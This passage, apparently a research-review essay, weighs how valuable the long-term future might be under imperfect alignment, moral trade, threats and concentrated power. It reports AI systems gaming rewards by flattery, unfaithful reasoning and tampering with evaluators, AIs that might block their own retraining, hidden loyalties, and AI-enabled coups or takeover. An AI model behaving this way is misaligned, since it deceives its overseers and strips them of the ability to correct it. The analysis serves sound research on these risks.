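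In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection with a "corrigible" AI, which doesn't share all our goals but doesn't resist correction. The first kind could run the galaxies with no further human input, so a mistake in its goals could last forever, whereas a mistake in a corrigible AI lasts only until somebody notices and fixes it.

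An AI might also aim for whatever people would endorse after thinking carefully. It could then try to learn what it didn't yet know about our values. But a mistake about what counts as careful thinking would affect everything it aimed for. For example, if it accepted whatever people believed after a century of flattery by machines, it would be acting on conclusions that earlier AIs had produced.

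Correction also depends on the people responsible for it. They won't fix a problem they don't see, such as digital minds whose lives are far worse than they could be, and an AI that obeys only a few people will keep those people's mistakes. In a 2019 post, Grace described the problem as a race between how quickly people can correct AI systems and how quickly those systems gain influence. If an AI gains most of its power in a few months, even a mistake that people would want to fix might become permanent.

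Grace gives another reason why errors might not reach the extremes. A system can reliably push towards some result without taking every opportunity to achieve it. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, while a maximizer with the same aim might build a mining empire to make sure of it. Customers generally want the job done without such extreme measures, so companies have some incentive to sell systems that don't maximize. She acknowledges that this incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer.

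### Between takeover and success

An AI could take control and still leave people something valuable. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximizes the sum of human values and some other set of values. It concludes that such a world could still be good, and that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, though the process of spelling them out is fragile. One reply adds that a thing can be plentiful without anyone aiming for it, as carbon dioxide emissions are today, so the world could still contain things people value that the AI's goals leave out.

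How much people would get depends on how the AI's version of human values and its other goal each scale with resources. If the former levels off after one galaxy and the latter is linear, the AI might give people one galaxy and keep the remaining 20 billion or so. That galaxy would provide over half the best feasible value on the logarithmic view discussed earlier, but almost none of it on a linear view.

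Now suppose that the AI values both good lives and paperclips linearly, gaining 1 unit from each galaxy of good lives and 1.1 from each galaxy of paperclips. It will use every galaxy for paperclips, even though it cares almost as much about good lives. A very small concern for people can therefore do more for them than a large one, if they need only a few resources and the AI gives them those first. The result would also be much better if some use of a galaxy served both goals at once.

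Other outcomes are hard to rank even when we know exactly what happens. *Varieties of doom* describes a simulated world run by an AI called CelestAI, where a person could be very happy even though everyone they meet may be the AI in disguise. A hedonist might consider this world close to ideal if it used its energy efficiently, while someone who values real friendship might think it had lost almost everything of value. The essay has a separate category of doom for failing to reach a hoped-for utopia in which people have defeated death.

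An approximately aligned AI could also produce a future worse than extinction. An AI that cares only about paperclips has little reason to create anyone who can suffer. An AI that shares most of our values may create enormous numbers of minds, so a mistake about their welfare could do far more harm. Suppose 90 percent of its resources support happy lives and 10 percent support equally intense misery. At the upper end of MacAskill's range, where suffering counts 10 times as much as happiness, that future achieves minus 10 percent of the possible value.

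Grace mentions an AI that sees how little people do to change the world, concludes that they like things as they are, and crushes any attempt at improvement. If such an AI took over today, it might preserve factory farming for as long as the AI lasted. The goal constructed in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* is a mathematically extreme near miss. It agrees with human values about nearly everything and disagrees only around the worst possible state. These cases show that being closer to human values isn't always safer, but not how often near misses would turn out this way.

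### What current models can tell us

What training rewards in today's AI systems already differs from what developers want. Developers reward models using human ratings, labels from other AI systems, or automatic checks, all of which are imperfect measures of how good an answer is. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a higher reward usually means a better answer early in training. With stronger optimization, models learn to produce answers that score well without being good. They may become long-winded, flatter the user, give reasoning that doesn't match how they reached an answer, or tamper with whatever evaluates them, but they rarely become useless at their tasks.

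Both sides can find support in this evidence. The models mostly do what their developers trained them to do, as Grace would expect, but less so as optimization increases, as extremal Goodhart predicts. Cassel and colleagues found that two models favoured others from the same family. This favouritism would matter a lot if it were a final goal of an AI dividing up the stars, but in an experiment it may be only a tendency learned in training.

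The same behaviour can come from very different goals, and the difference would matter far more if the AI were more powerful. A model that flatters people might pursue approval for its own sake, in which case a much more capable version might fill galaxies with minds designed to approve of it. Or it might only have learned that compliments go well in certain conversations, and have no goal that applies to how a galaxy should be used.

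Current tests also cover only situations that researchers can build and judge. The largest losses would come from options that nobody has thought of yet, chosen by systems that might be able to prevent their own retraining. Good behaviour in these tests is some evidence that training can teach ordinary human judgments, but much weaker evidence about what the same training would produce in a system able to reshape the world.

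## How moral agreement and trade could raise the value kept

Even if very few possible futures are mostly great, people could work out which ones they are and aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers three routes to a mostly-great future. Most people could come to hold accurate moral views and act on them, a minority could do so and trade with everyone else, or people could bring about such a future as a side effect of pursuing other goals. MacAskill, who wrote the essay with Moorhouse, once put Flourishing below 1 percent, and these arguments helped raise his estimate.

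The first route requires people to want what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who gives to a dog shelter because she loves dogs has this motive only if she would switch to another cause on learning that it did more good. MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect this kind of agreement. Some of them think that even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of reaching a near-best future.

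### How far people already agree

Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and over the past few centuries many countries have abolished slavery and become democracies. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat this as weak evidence that people will agree about morality in future, because health and wealth help with almost any goal.

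Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The trend toward agreement may also be less uniform than it looks. Forethought cites a 2024 study, which it hasn't checked, that found Western countries and the rest of the world have moved further apart over the last 40 years on issues such as divorce and euthanasia.

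Past moral progress also depended heavily on victims who could speak up for themselves. Digital minds that companies have trained to be content won't organize a strike, and people who are never created can't argue for their own creation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. In a footnote, Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. This model assumes that reflection doesn't lead towards any particular view, which is what people disagree about. If good arguments pulled everyone even slightly towards the same view, the distance would eventually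 stop growing.

In a comment on the summary, OscarD suggested that most people just follow the morality of polite society, but that the few who really try to find out what is good could gradually persuade the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread more easily than good ones, even among people who reason very well. OscarD thought truth would still have some influence unless true ideas were systematically worse at spreading. That seems right if society has many generations for such persuasion, but an early lock-in could leave it with very few.

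### Better advice, more wealth and more patience

Advanced AI could give people far more opportunity to reflect. According to Forethought, each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years of thought. This would probably clear up many factual mistakes and logical errors. People might still disagree, because they could start from different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting. They might also ignore the result. Someone who learned that, after years of ethical reflection, they would no longer spend money on a birthday present for their partner might well buy the present anyway. Others might ask only for advice that takes their religion or politics for granted, as politicians do when they choose advisers.

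AI might also be bad at this kind of advice. In the forum discussion Tremlett announced in April 2026, one participant warned that AI could become better at making weak philosophical arguments sound convincing than at finding good ones, since developers have no quick way to check the answers. Another replied that AI had been pretty good at philosophy so far, and that philosophy, unlike science, can be done without waiting for experiments.

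Another reason for hope is that people may give away a larger share of their money as they get richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 10 million × ln(x) + y, where x is the dollars they spend on themselves and y the dollars they spend on doing good. Each of the first 10 million dollars adds more to their satisfaction if they spend it on themselves, and every dollar after that adds more if they spend it on doing good. They would therefore give away nothing from an income of $5 million, but 99 percent of an income of $1 billion. If AI makes people millions of times richer, most of the world's resources could go toward doing good even if people want this only weakly.

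But some selfish wants may never be satisfied. A person might want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or to build more shrines to himself than his rival has. If each extra dollar spent on shrines gives him 1.01 units of satisfaction and each dollar spent on others gives him 1, he will spend everything above roughly the first $10 million on shrines.

Today's billionaires are a rough test of how much very rich people give away. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5 percent. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Nobody records their total giving directly, so Forethought starts from an estimate that people with over $30 million together gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so their share would be $40–50 billion if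 they gave in proportion to their wealth.

Most of the $800 billion is income that billionaires have reinvested rather than spent. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20–50 percent of what they spend. It is unclear what they will eventually do with the savings. The 6 percent figure is therefore some reason to doubt that great wealth makes people altruistic, but it is little evidence of how people would act if they could already buy everything they wanted for themselves.

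Patience could do more than generosity to make the future good. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, described two hopeful stories. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in, and in the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. He found the second story more important because he expected patient people, who tend to save more and have more children, to dominate after a thousand years. He expected a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term values, with successful bargaining, to be perhaps 10 times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

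Suppose patient altruists start with 1 percent of the world's wealth, which grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 4 percent. They would own half of all wealth after about 480 years. After 30 years, though, they would have only 1.3 percent, so they would gain little if people divided up the stars within a generation. If people with a patient but misguided ideology started with 4 percent and also earned 5 percent a year, the altruists could never own more than a fifth.

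Patience also matters in the race between settlers, in which a group that spends more on living well falls far behind. In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that people who want to create good lives can expand almost as fast as anyone else and create those lives afterwards. The extra instructions for doing so might slow their probes by a trillionth, which would leave them only a hundredth of a light year behind after their rivals had travelled 10 billion light years. Because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, the race would end before the gap became significant.

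This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eliminate everything valuable. It assumes that the altruists enter the race at the same time and keep their original goals for billions of years. Shulman thought error-correcting codes could protect the goals. One commenter doubted that anyone would pay to send such probes and worried that the probes might suffer.

### Would knowing what is right be enough?

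MacAskill and Moorhouse also pose a more general dilemma as an argument against expecting widespread moral agreement. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, clever people with good advice have something to discover, and their beliefs may well converge. But the truth could strike most people as bizarre. Some philosophers think that believing an act is right automatically gives a person some motivation to do it. In that case, people might avoid learning moral truths that would demand a lot of them, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If people can instead believe an act is right without being motivated to do it, they might accept the truth and carry on as before.

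If realism is false and "best" means whatever a person would prefer after ideal reflection, people's ideals would be closer to what they already want, but people would have much less reason to agree. With nothing outside their own preferences to guide them, even two hedonistic utilitarians could disagree about which experience is best or what kind of mind produces it most efficiently. Each might then think the other's galaxies were wasted, as in Carlsmith's example.

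Forethought discusses two replies. The first is that everyone might agree on whichever experiences most strongly attract the minds that have them. But people already value some experiences they find unpleasant, such as hard exercise or sad films. The second is that people who have finished reflecting might want others to get what they want too. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

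The realist half of the dilemma seems the weaker one. If selfish wants can be fully satisfied, a person who knows the moral truth and cares about it only slightly could still devote most of an enormous fortune to it. The antirealist half depends on how narrow a range of futures counts as close to the best, since an easygoing liberal, for example, doesn't need the rest of the universe to share her values.

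The dilemma also makes it harder to defend the popular position that humans would agree with each other after reflection while AIs and aliens would not. If the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, shared human preferences aren't specific enough to lead everyone to it. Something that persuades very different people, such as a decisive argument, might well persuade other kinds of mind too.

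### Trading with people who want something else

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the second route the most likely way to get close to a near-best future. It needs only a minority with accurate moral views, perhaps as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. The minority would get help from everyone else through moral trade, an exchange that improves the outcome according to every party's moral views. Ord's *Moral Trade* distinguishes this from ordinary trade, in which people exchange things to make themselves better off. For example, Annie might agree to stop littering if Bob, who hates litter, starts recycling.

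The political scientist Pelc (2025) points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that moral trades depend on differences in belief, which people usually see as an obstacle to cooperation. He thinks even pro-life and pro-choice advocates could find bargains that both prefer. Some people would refuse on principle because they think it is wrong to bargain over a moral duty.

Moral trade could produce Forethought's division of the universe, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get the rest. Suppose the utilitarians start with 1 percent of every galaxy and the common-sense group has the other 99 percent. Without trade, the utilitarians can achieve 1 percent of what they want. But they can offer their 1 percent of the Milky Way in exchange for the common-sense group's share of the other 20 billion or so galaxies. If that group cares only about the Milky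 Way, it gains from the deal, and the utilitarians end up with almost every galaxy.

The deal fails if the majority wants the distant galaxies even slightly. Suppose it values each one a millionth as much as the Milky Way, and that these values add up. Its share of the distant galaxies is then worth about 20,000 Milky Ways to it, and the minority can offer only a hundredth of the Milky Way. In exchange, the minority would get at most 10,000 galaxies, on top of the roughly 200 million it already had.

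Groups could also trade across time. Someone who discounts the future by 2 percent a year values a galaxy available in a thousand years at about one 400-millionth of a galaxy available now. A patient group could therefore buy almost all of the distant future from impatient people by offering them a little more today. Such trades could give patient people control much sooner than investing would, if both sides could rely on the contract. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make contracts practically unbreakable and find deals that people would otherwise miss.

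Trade could also help those who can't take part in it. If most people didn't care how digital minds fared but could improve those minds' lives cheaply, a minority that did care could pay the majority to do it.

In the April 2026 discussion, Moorhouse described a disagreement that trade might settle. Some people want the future to stay recognizably human, while others think a great future would have to be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. If the first group would be happy with a human Milky Way, a deal looks easy. But if they want humans or human values to guide every galaxy, the two groups are competing for the same galaxies.

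### When both sides want every galaxy

Two groups with linear views gain little from trade when they want different things. Suppose one group controls 10 percent of the galaxies and the other 90 percent, and each values only its own favourite kind of mind. Any galaxy one group gains, the other loses, so the smaller group gets 10 percent of what it wants with or without trade. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

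The exception is a use of resources that serves both views at once, such as creating minds that are both blissful and wise. Suppose a galaxy used this way is 80 percent as good as the best possible galaxy on each view. If half of all galaxies are used this way and the larger group uses the rest as it likes, the larger group still achieves 90 percent of what it wants, while the smaller group goes from 10 to 40 percent. This works only because the two 80 percent figures add up to more than 100 percent. If each view has one very specific best use and everything else is far worse, no mixed use will come close to the best on both views.

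A linear view's prospects therefore depend largely on how many resources its supporters control when bargaining starts. Forethought's rough guess is that people with altruistic preferences will make up a share of those with roughly linear preferences that is about ten times their share of the population. The share is higher because few people today care about using whole galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But it could fall as reflection or great wealth leads other people to develop linear preferences.

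If linear groups kept resources in proportion to their numbers and everyone else settled for very little, altruists who made up 1 in 1,000 people would end up with about 1 percent of the total, ten times their share of the population. To get 5–10 percent, they would need to be between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 people. They would also all have to want the same thing, which today's altruists certainly don't. Forethought guesses the factor of ten rather than deriving it, so these figures illustrate what the guess implies and don't estimate how good the future is likely to be.

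When people bargain also matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts might give up their claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a good life now, but once they are extremely rich, they may want the galaxies. People are also still unsure what they would want after reflection, so they have reason to accept a fair procedure before they find out whom it favours. Both are reasons to make some agreements early, but they conflict with the case for postponing decisions about space until people understand them better.

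Trade also needs several parties with real power. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody with good values to trade with. Majorities can also block trade by banning what a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that bans on MDMA and psychedelics may already do this by a hedonist's standards.

### Threats that could erase the gains

Bargaining also lets people profit from threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. This is a value-destroying threat, a commitment to make the world worse by another party's values unless that party concedes something. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

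A threat can do a lot of harm even if nobody carries it out. If altruists had 10 percent of all resources and gave up half of that to prevent threats, the value they could achieve would fall from 10 to 5 percent. They might also be less willing than others to make threats. If altruists refused to give in, others would have less reason to threaten them, but only if those others believed in time that altruists would refuse.

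If someone carries out a threat, even with a small share of resources, the harm can be enormous on views that weigh bad things heavily. The same is true of suffering that people tolerate, but threats could be worse because the person making one deliberately chooses whatever the victim most wants to avoid.

Forethought sets out how various moral views would fare if groups traded and also used a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats. The last column shows what would happen if everyone could prevent these threats:

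| Moral view | Mostly-great future if people carry out threats? | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads aggregated jointly, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads aggregated jointly, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Much more likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads aggregated separately | Unlikely, and the total could be zero or negative | Much more likely |
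| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups' goals are compatible | Still unlikely without compatible goals |
| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Still unlikely without compatible goals |

Bounded views that aggregate goods and bads separately are the most exposed to threats, because extra goods can't make up for the harm. Preventing threats would help these views most, since a small share of the galaxies could satisfy them. It would help linear views much less, because their supporters would still have to compete for resources.

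Preventing threats may be difficult. Forethought notes that courts already punish blackmail and can cancel contracts signed under duress, but the law doesn't rule out every value-destroying threat. For instance, it is usually legal to threaten not to do something good. Any authority able to stop threats across many star systems would also have enormous power. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied the problem closely and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. Their table therefore gives their judgments about what would follow from threats, but doesn't estimate how common threats would be.

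### Good outcomes that nobody aims for

On the third route, nobody needs to care about doing good in general. People have become far richer over the past few centuries because trade usually benefits both sides, even though hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. Perhaps people who pursue what is best for themselves could likewise produce a mostly-great future, as in Christiano's first story.

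Forethought thinks self-interest could lead people to the best experiences if only wellbeing matters and it adds up across people, and if having a good experience reveals that it is good. People who try many experiences would then come to prefer the best ones. Even so, the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person. In that case, a self-interested person would have no reason to create a different kind of mind to enjoy them.

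Self-interest also gives people little reason to create enough happy lives. Christiano thought large populations were a huge source of value, and doubted that selfish people would create nearly as many lives as they could. He suspected that altruists would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 percent of the resources. Selfish people might also create digital servants with bad lives if the servants were useful.

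A better chance might come from things that are good in themselves and also useful for almost any purpose. If knowledge is one of these, any ambitious civilization will produce a lot of it. But a civilization that pursued knowledge only for its usefulness would stop once learning more was no longer useful, even if further knowledge would still be good in itself. It would also have no reason to produce valuable things that it had no use for.

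## When a small group controls aligned AI

A minority with accurate moral views can improve the future through trade only if it has something to offer. It might have nothing to offer if advanced AI obeyed one person or a small group, who would then decide the future alone. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would be doing what its controllers wanted.

### How a few people could take charge

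In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills that help people seize power, such as strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the projects that develop this AI are the most likely to use it to stage a coup, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

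*AI-enabled coups*, a forum summary of the report, points out that even dictators currently need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government. If enough of those people refuse to cooperate, the dictator may fall. A ruler whose AI could do their work would have much less to fear if they refused.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group's control of AI could lead to a coup. Leaders might make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone might give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people might keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

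Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. The candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins, and most people go along with this because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

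80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though it notes a lot of uncertainty about the problem's scope. A forum post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, warns that AI could make states both more stable and more totalitarian than any before. Stability matters because a bad regime that soon collapsed would reduce the future's value only slightly.

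### The case for a well-advised ruler

Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts were hopeful even if one person gains secure control of the world and has a superintelligent AI that obeys them. As Forethought presents their argument, under the right conditions the ruler would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about.

The argument has some merit, because the ruler could ask the AI which of their beliefs were false and which of their arguments failed. With 20 billion galaxies available, even a weak concern for others might determine how the ruler used most of them.

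A secure ruler would also have fewer reasons to be cruel. Many tyrants have killed rivals because they feared being killed, or robbed people of land or labour they wanted. Davidson (2025) suggests in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, that even narcissists and psychopaths often treat people badly because they gain from it. Once they ruled the world and had everything they needed, they would have less to gain.

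Better information could prevent other disasters. The famine during China's Great Leap Forward was so deadly partly because frightened officials reported harvests that didn't exist. An honest AI could have counted the grain and reported the real total. And if several issues all have to go right at once, as in MacAskill's argument about value as a product of many factors, a single wise ruler might do better than a group whose members each settle one issue.

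### Why the ruler might never ask

All of this depends on the ruler wanting to find out what is good, and Forethought doubts that most people want to. People today rarely act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality or wanted to learn what they were missing. They like certain things, including their own power, and want more of them. Many would see the person they might become after ideal reflection as an unpleasant stranger whose advice they had no reason to take.

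The AI could volunteer its arguments, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought might not persuade them now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A ruler who never aged would have more time than the priest to learn the background, but they would have to stay interested, and they could tell an obedient AI to stop raising the subject.

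Even a ruler who lives forever will probably begin an open-ended moral inquiry and follow where it leads only if, in any given century, they are more likely to begin it than to rule it out. A defender might reply that the ruler only has to become curious once. If there is a 1 percent chance each century that they begin the inquiry, they would be 99 percent likely to do so over 50,000 years. But suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each century that they do something to rule it out, such as making their faith immune to evidence. The chance that the inquiry comes first is then only about one in three, even if they live forever.

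Nobody has good evidence about those odds. One commenter on *Alignment to evil* observes that no human has ever held power as complete and secure as an AI-backed dictator would. Another wouldn't rely on human psychology to improve such a person over time, because the dictator might merge with the AI and stop being psychologically human, or remove the human tendency to change one's values in response to abstract arguments. The dictator might also not keep other people alive long enough to come to care about them.

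The way people gain power makes a good outcome less likely. Davidson expects that someone who seized the world for themselves would probably be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). A better person might take over because they believed that someone worse would otherwise do it. But they would have to be very confident in their own judgment to impose it on everyone, and very confident people may be the least likely to question their values.

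A ruler would also lose the critics who might correct them. In the past, rulers often had to listen to victims of injustice because they needed their work. Leopold II of Belgium shows how much such constraints can matter. He reigned under a constitution at home, but in the Congo, which he controlled personally, his agents used forced labour and terrible violence to collect rubber.

Leopold exploited people for money, whereas a ruler with advanced AI would have no use for forced labour. This is a reasonable argument against expecting deliberate exploitation, but it does much less to rule out neglect. A ruler could treat every human kindly and still never wonder how the digital minds were doing, and those minds might have no way to make anyone care.

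### How many rulers does a good future need?

Forethought's other objection is that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. A simple calculation shows when this matters.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would reach the right view and act on it if they held secure power. If n rulers are chosen at random and given equal shares of everything, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The expected share of power held by such rulers is 0.1 percent however many rulers there are, but the actual share varies much more when there are few.

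| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one reaches the right view | Expected share held by that view | Standard deviation of that share | Expected value with ideal trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2 points | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0 points | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 57% |

If the right view is linear and everyone else's resources produce nothing of value, the third column is also the expected value of the future without trade. With a single ruler, the future has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best possible and otherwise has no value. With 1,000 rulers, it will almost certainly achieve less than 1 percent of the possible value. The two prospects are equally good on the gamble scale.

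So on a linear view, concentrating power in a small, randomly chosen group lowers expected value only by preventing trade, though that loss could be enormous. The last column assumes that any rulers with the right view can obtain 90 percent of all resources, because the others care about only a small part of the universe. If the others all want to use every galaxy for their own purposes, there is little to trade, and the figures in the last column fall towards 0.1 percent.

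On other views, concentrating power does harm even without trade. On the logarithmic view discussed earlier, for example, a ruler who used a thousandth of the 10²² star systems well would achieve about 86 percent of the possible value. A thousand random rulers who never traded would then achieve about 55 percent in expectation, compared with still only 0.1 percent for a single random ruler.

The calculation also assumes that the rulers are a fair sample of humanity, which people who seize power would not be. If only one in 10,000 people who seize power would reach the right view, the expected share falls to 0.01 percent. On a linear view without trade, choosing a world dictator by lottery would then have ten times the expected value of letting someone take power in a coup.

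The same arithmetic applies to cruelty. Suppose one person in 100 would use their share of the universe to torment others. The chance of at least one such ruler is 1 percent with a single ruler and 63 percent with a hundred, although the expected share of resources controlled by cruel rulers is 1 percent either way. Someone who thinks even a little torment can outweigh any amount of happiness might therefore prefer a single ruler. But if the other rulers could stop the cruel ones, a hundred rulers would be safer.

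The hopeful readers would mostly object to the figure of one in 1,000. If nine in ten people would reach the right view once they had power and good advice, a single randomly chosen ruler would give a 90 percent chance of a very good future, and adding more rulers could raise that chance only slightly. The number of rulers matters most when good values are rare, but common enough that a large group would probably include someone who holds them.

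### Seeking power for yourself

Someone who accepts that good values are rare might decide to seize power because they think nobody else can be trusted with it. Forethought rejects this argument, using hypothetical numbers.

Suppose people's values would never converge, you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you might raise the value of the future by about one part in a million.

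Now suppose that many humans, AIs and aliens would, under the right conditions, largely agree about what is good, and that Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent. Raising Surviving by a thousandth of a percentage point would then add as much value as that effort to gain power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devoted their life to the problem could raise it by more. Since we don't know which situation we are in, they conclude that we should act much more as if other people's values might converge with ours.

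This is a sensible answer for most people, but it is weakest for those best placed to stage a coup, since a head of state or the leader of an AI project starts with far more than a billionth of all power. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and say there may be other objections to seeking power. One is that other people can't tell a ruler with rare good values from one who merely claims to have them, so they have good reason to stop anyone who seeks such power.

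### Preventing races and threats

A single authority could also prevent some of the losses that competition causes. Settlers would not have to race rivals to the stars, and only the ruler could blackmail altruists by threatening to mistreat animals or digital minds. The ruler could also stop people from using AI to invent new weapons. Otherwise, society might need a defence against every new weapon anyone thought of. 80,000 Hours lists, as one of the main arguments against prioritising the problem of concentrated power, that such power might reduce other risks from AI.

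How much this matters depends on whether trade would otherwise work. In the last column of the table, 1,000 rulers achieve 57 percent of the possible value. Threats that destroyed half of that would leave about 28 percent, still far more than a single random ruler achieves. But if the rulers all wanted the same galaxies, they would achieve only about 0.1 percent even without threats, and a few threats, if carried out, could make 1,000 rulers worse than one.

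A small group could combine the disadvantages of rule by one person with those of power spread among many. Five rulers with an AI each would be unlikely to include anyone with rare good values, but they could still race and threaten each other. Reducing the group to one ruler might require the kind of struggle that a single authority is supposed to prevent.

A world government with limited powers could prevent threats by banning extortion, while leaving people free to use their own galaxies as they liked. Forethought isn't sure that groups with different values would all accept such a legal system, or that it would last. If they accepted it and it lasted, it could provide much of the protection that a dictator offers and still let people trade.

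### Would an AI takeover be worse?

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover, though he gives no numbers. People who worry about AI takeover often assume instead that almost any human ruler would be better.

Davidson first compares an average human with an average AI system. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and life often still does. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He thought the models of early 2025 were kinder and more honest than most people, and expected future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

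But average values matter less than the values of the humans or AI systems that would actually take over. We know roughly how much human values vary, and much less about what future AI systems will want. Suppose we score human values at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values at 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 because we are so unsure about them. If any human or AI system scoring below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, even though AI systems have better values on average.

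Davidson draws a similar graph but explains that it is flawed, because whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and only partly on its ultimate goals. An AI with good goals might still take over to achieve them. If seizing power had nothing to do with the scores in the example, the averages would stay at 0 and 1, and the AI would again be better. Davidson thinks the truth is in between, so a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but only moderate evidence that it had bad goals.

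He adds that humans are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful, and more likely to make disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats. A human ruler who takes the AI's advice would be less likely to make such mistakes. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which he acknowledges weakens his case because it might teach AI to value steady progress or efficient use of resources for its own sake. An AI with those drives could waste much of the future, though he would still expect it to create a lot of value by human standards.

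Commenters on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is. One accepted Davidson's conclusion only if alignment is easy, and expected this kind of training to make alignment harder. Another repeated the worry that a capable AI might behave well in training whatever its real goals were.

Experiments haven't settled this. A commenter on an earlier version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected studies of language models playing economic games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for humans. In another, successive generations of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to cooperate at all. The commenter noted that the models had nothing to gain or lose. The models are also old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

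A different objection is that an AI is more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone. Human rulers usually want something from other people, even if it is only fear or admiration, so they have a reason to keep some of them alive. One participant in the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that a dictator could replace his subjects with AI companions he liked better, and might then kill more than 95 percent of humanity and leave the rest powerless. The participant considered this little better than extinction. The other side answered that it would be better because survivors might one day change things. Their chances of doing so depend on whether the ruler could make his regime last forever.

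Most of this argument is about how the ruler would treat people nearby. On a linear view, nearly all the value is in distant galaxies, and another commenter thought that few power-hungry people care what happens there. The area around the dictator might be terrible while most of the universe was pretty good. If he kept the Milky Way and let others use the other 20 billion or so galaxies, his misrule would waste only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, unless it caused enough suffering to outweigh the good elsewhere. But if he left the other galaxies empty, he would waste almost all of it.

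A critic replied that an ideally power-seeking ruler would keep those galaxies for himself, sending probes to collect their matter and energy so that he could live as long as physics allowed.

A human takeover attempt could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI under control. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. A successful coup would therefore be some evidence that the AI was obedient, but the plotters couldn't count on that beforehand.

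## Falling short of the best versus being worse than extinction

How far the future falls short of the best is a separate question from the sign of the future, which is whether its expected value is above or below that of extinction. A dictator who kept everyone comfortable but left the distant galaxies empty would, on a linear view, waste almost all the possible value, but his future would still be better than extinction. If he filled those galaxies with tormented minds, the result would be worse than an empty universe.

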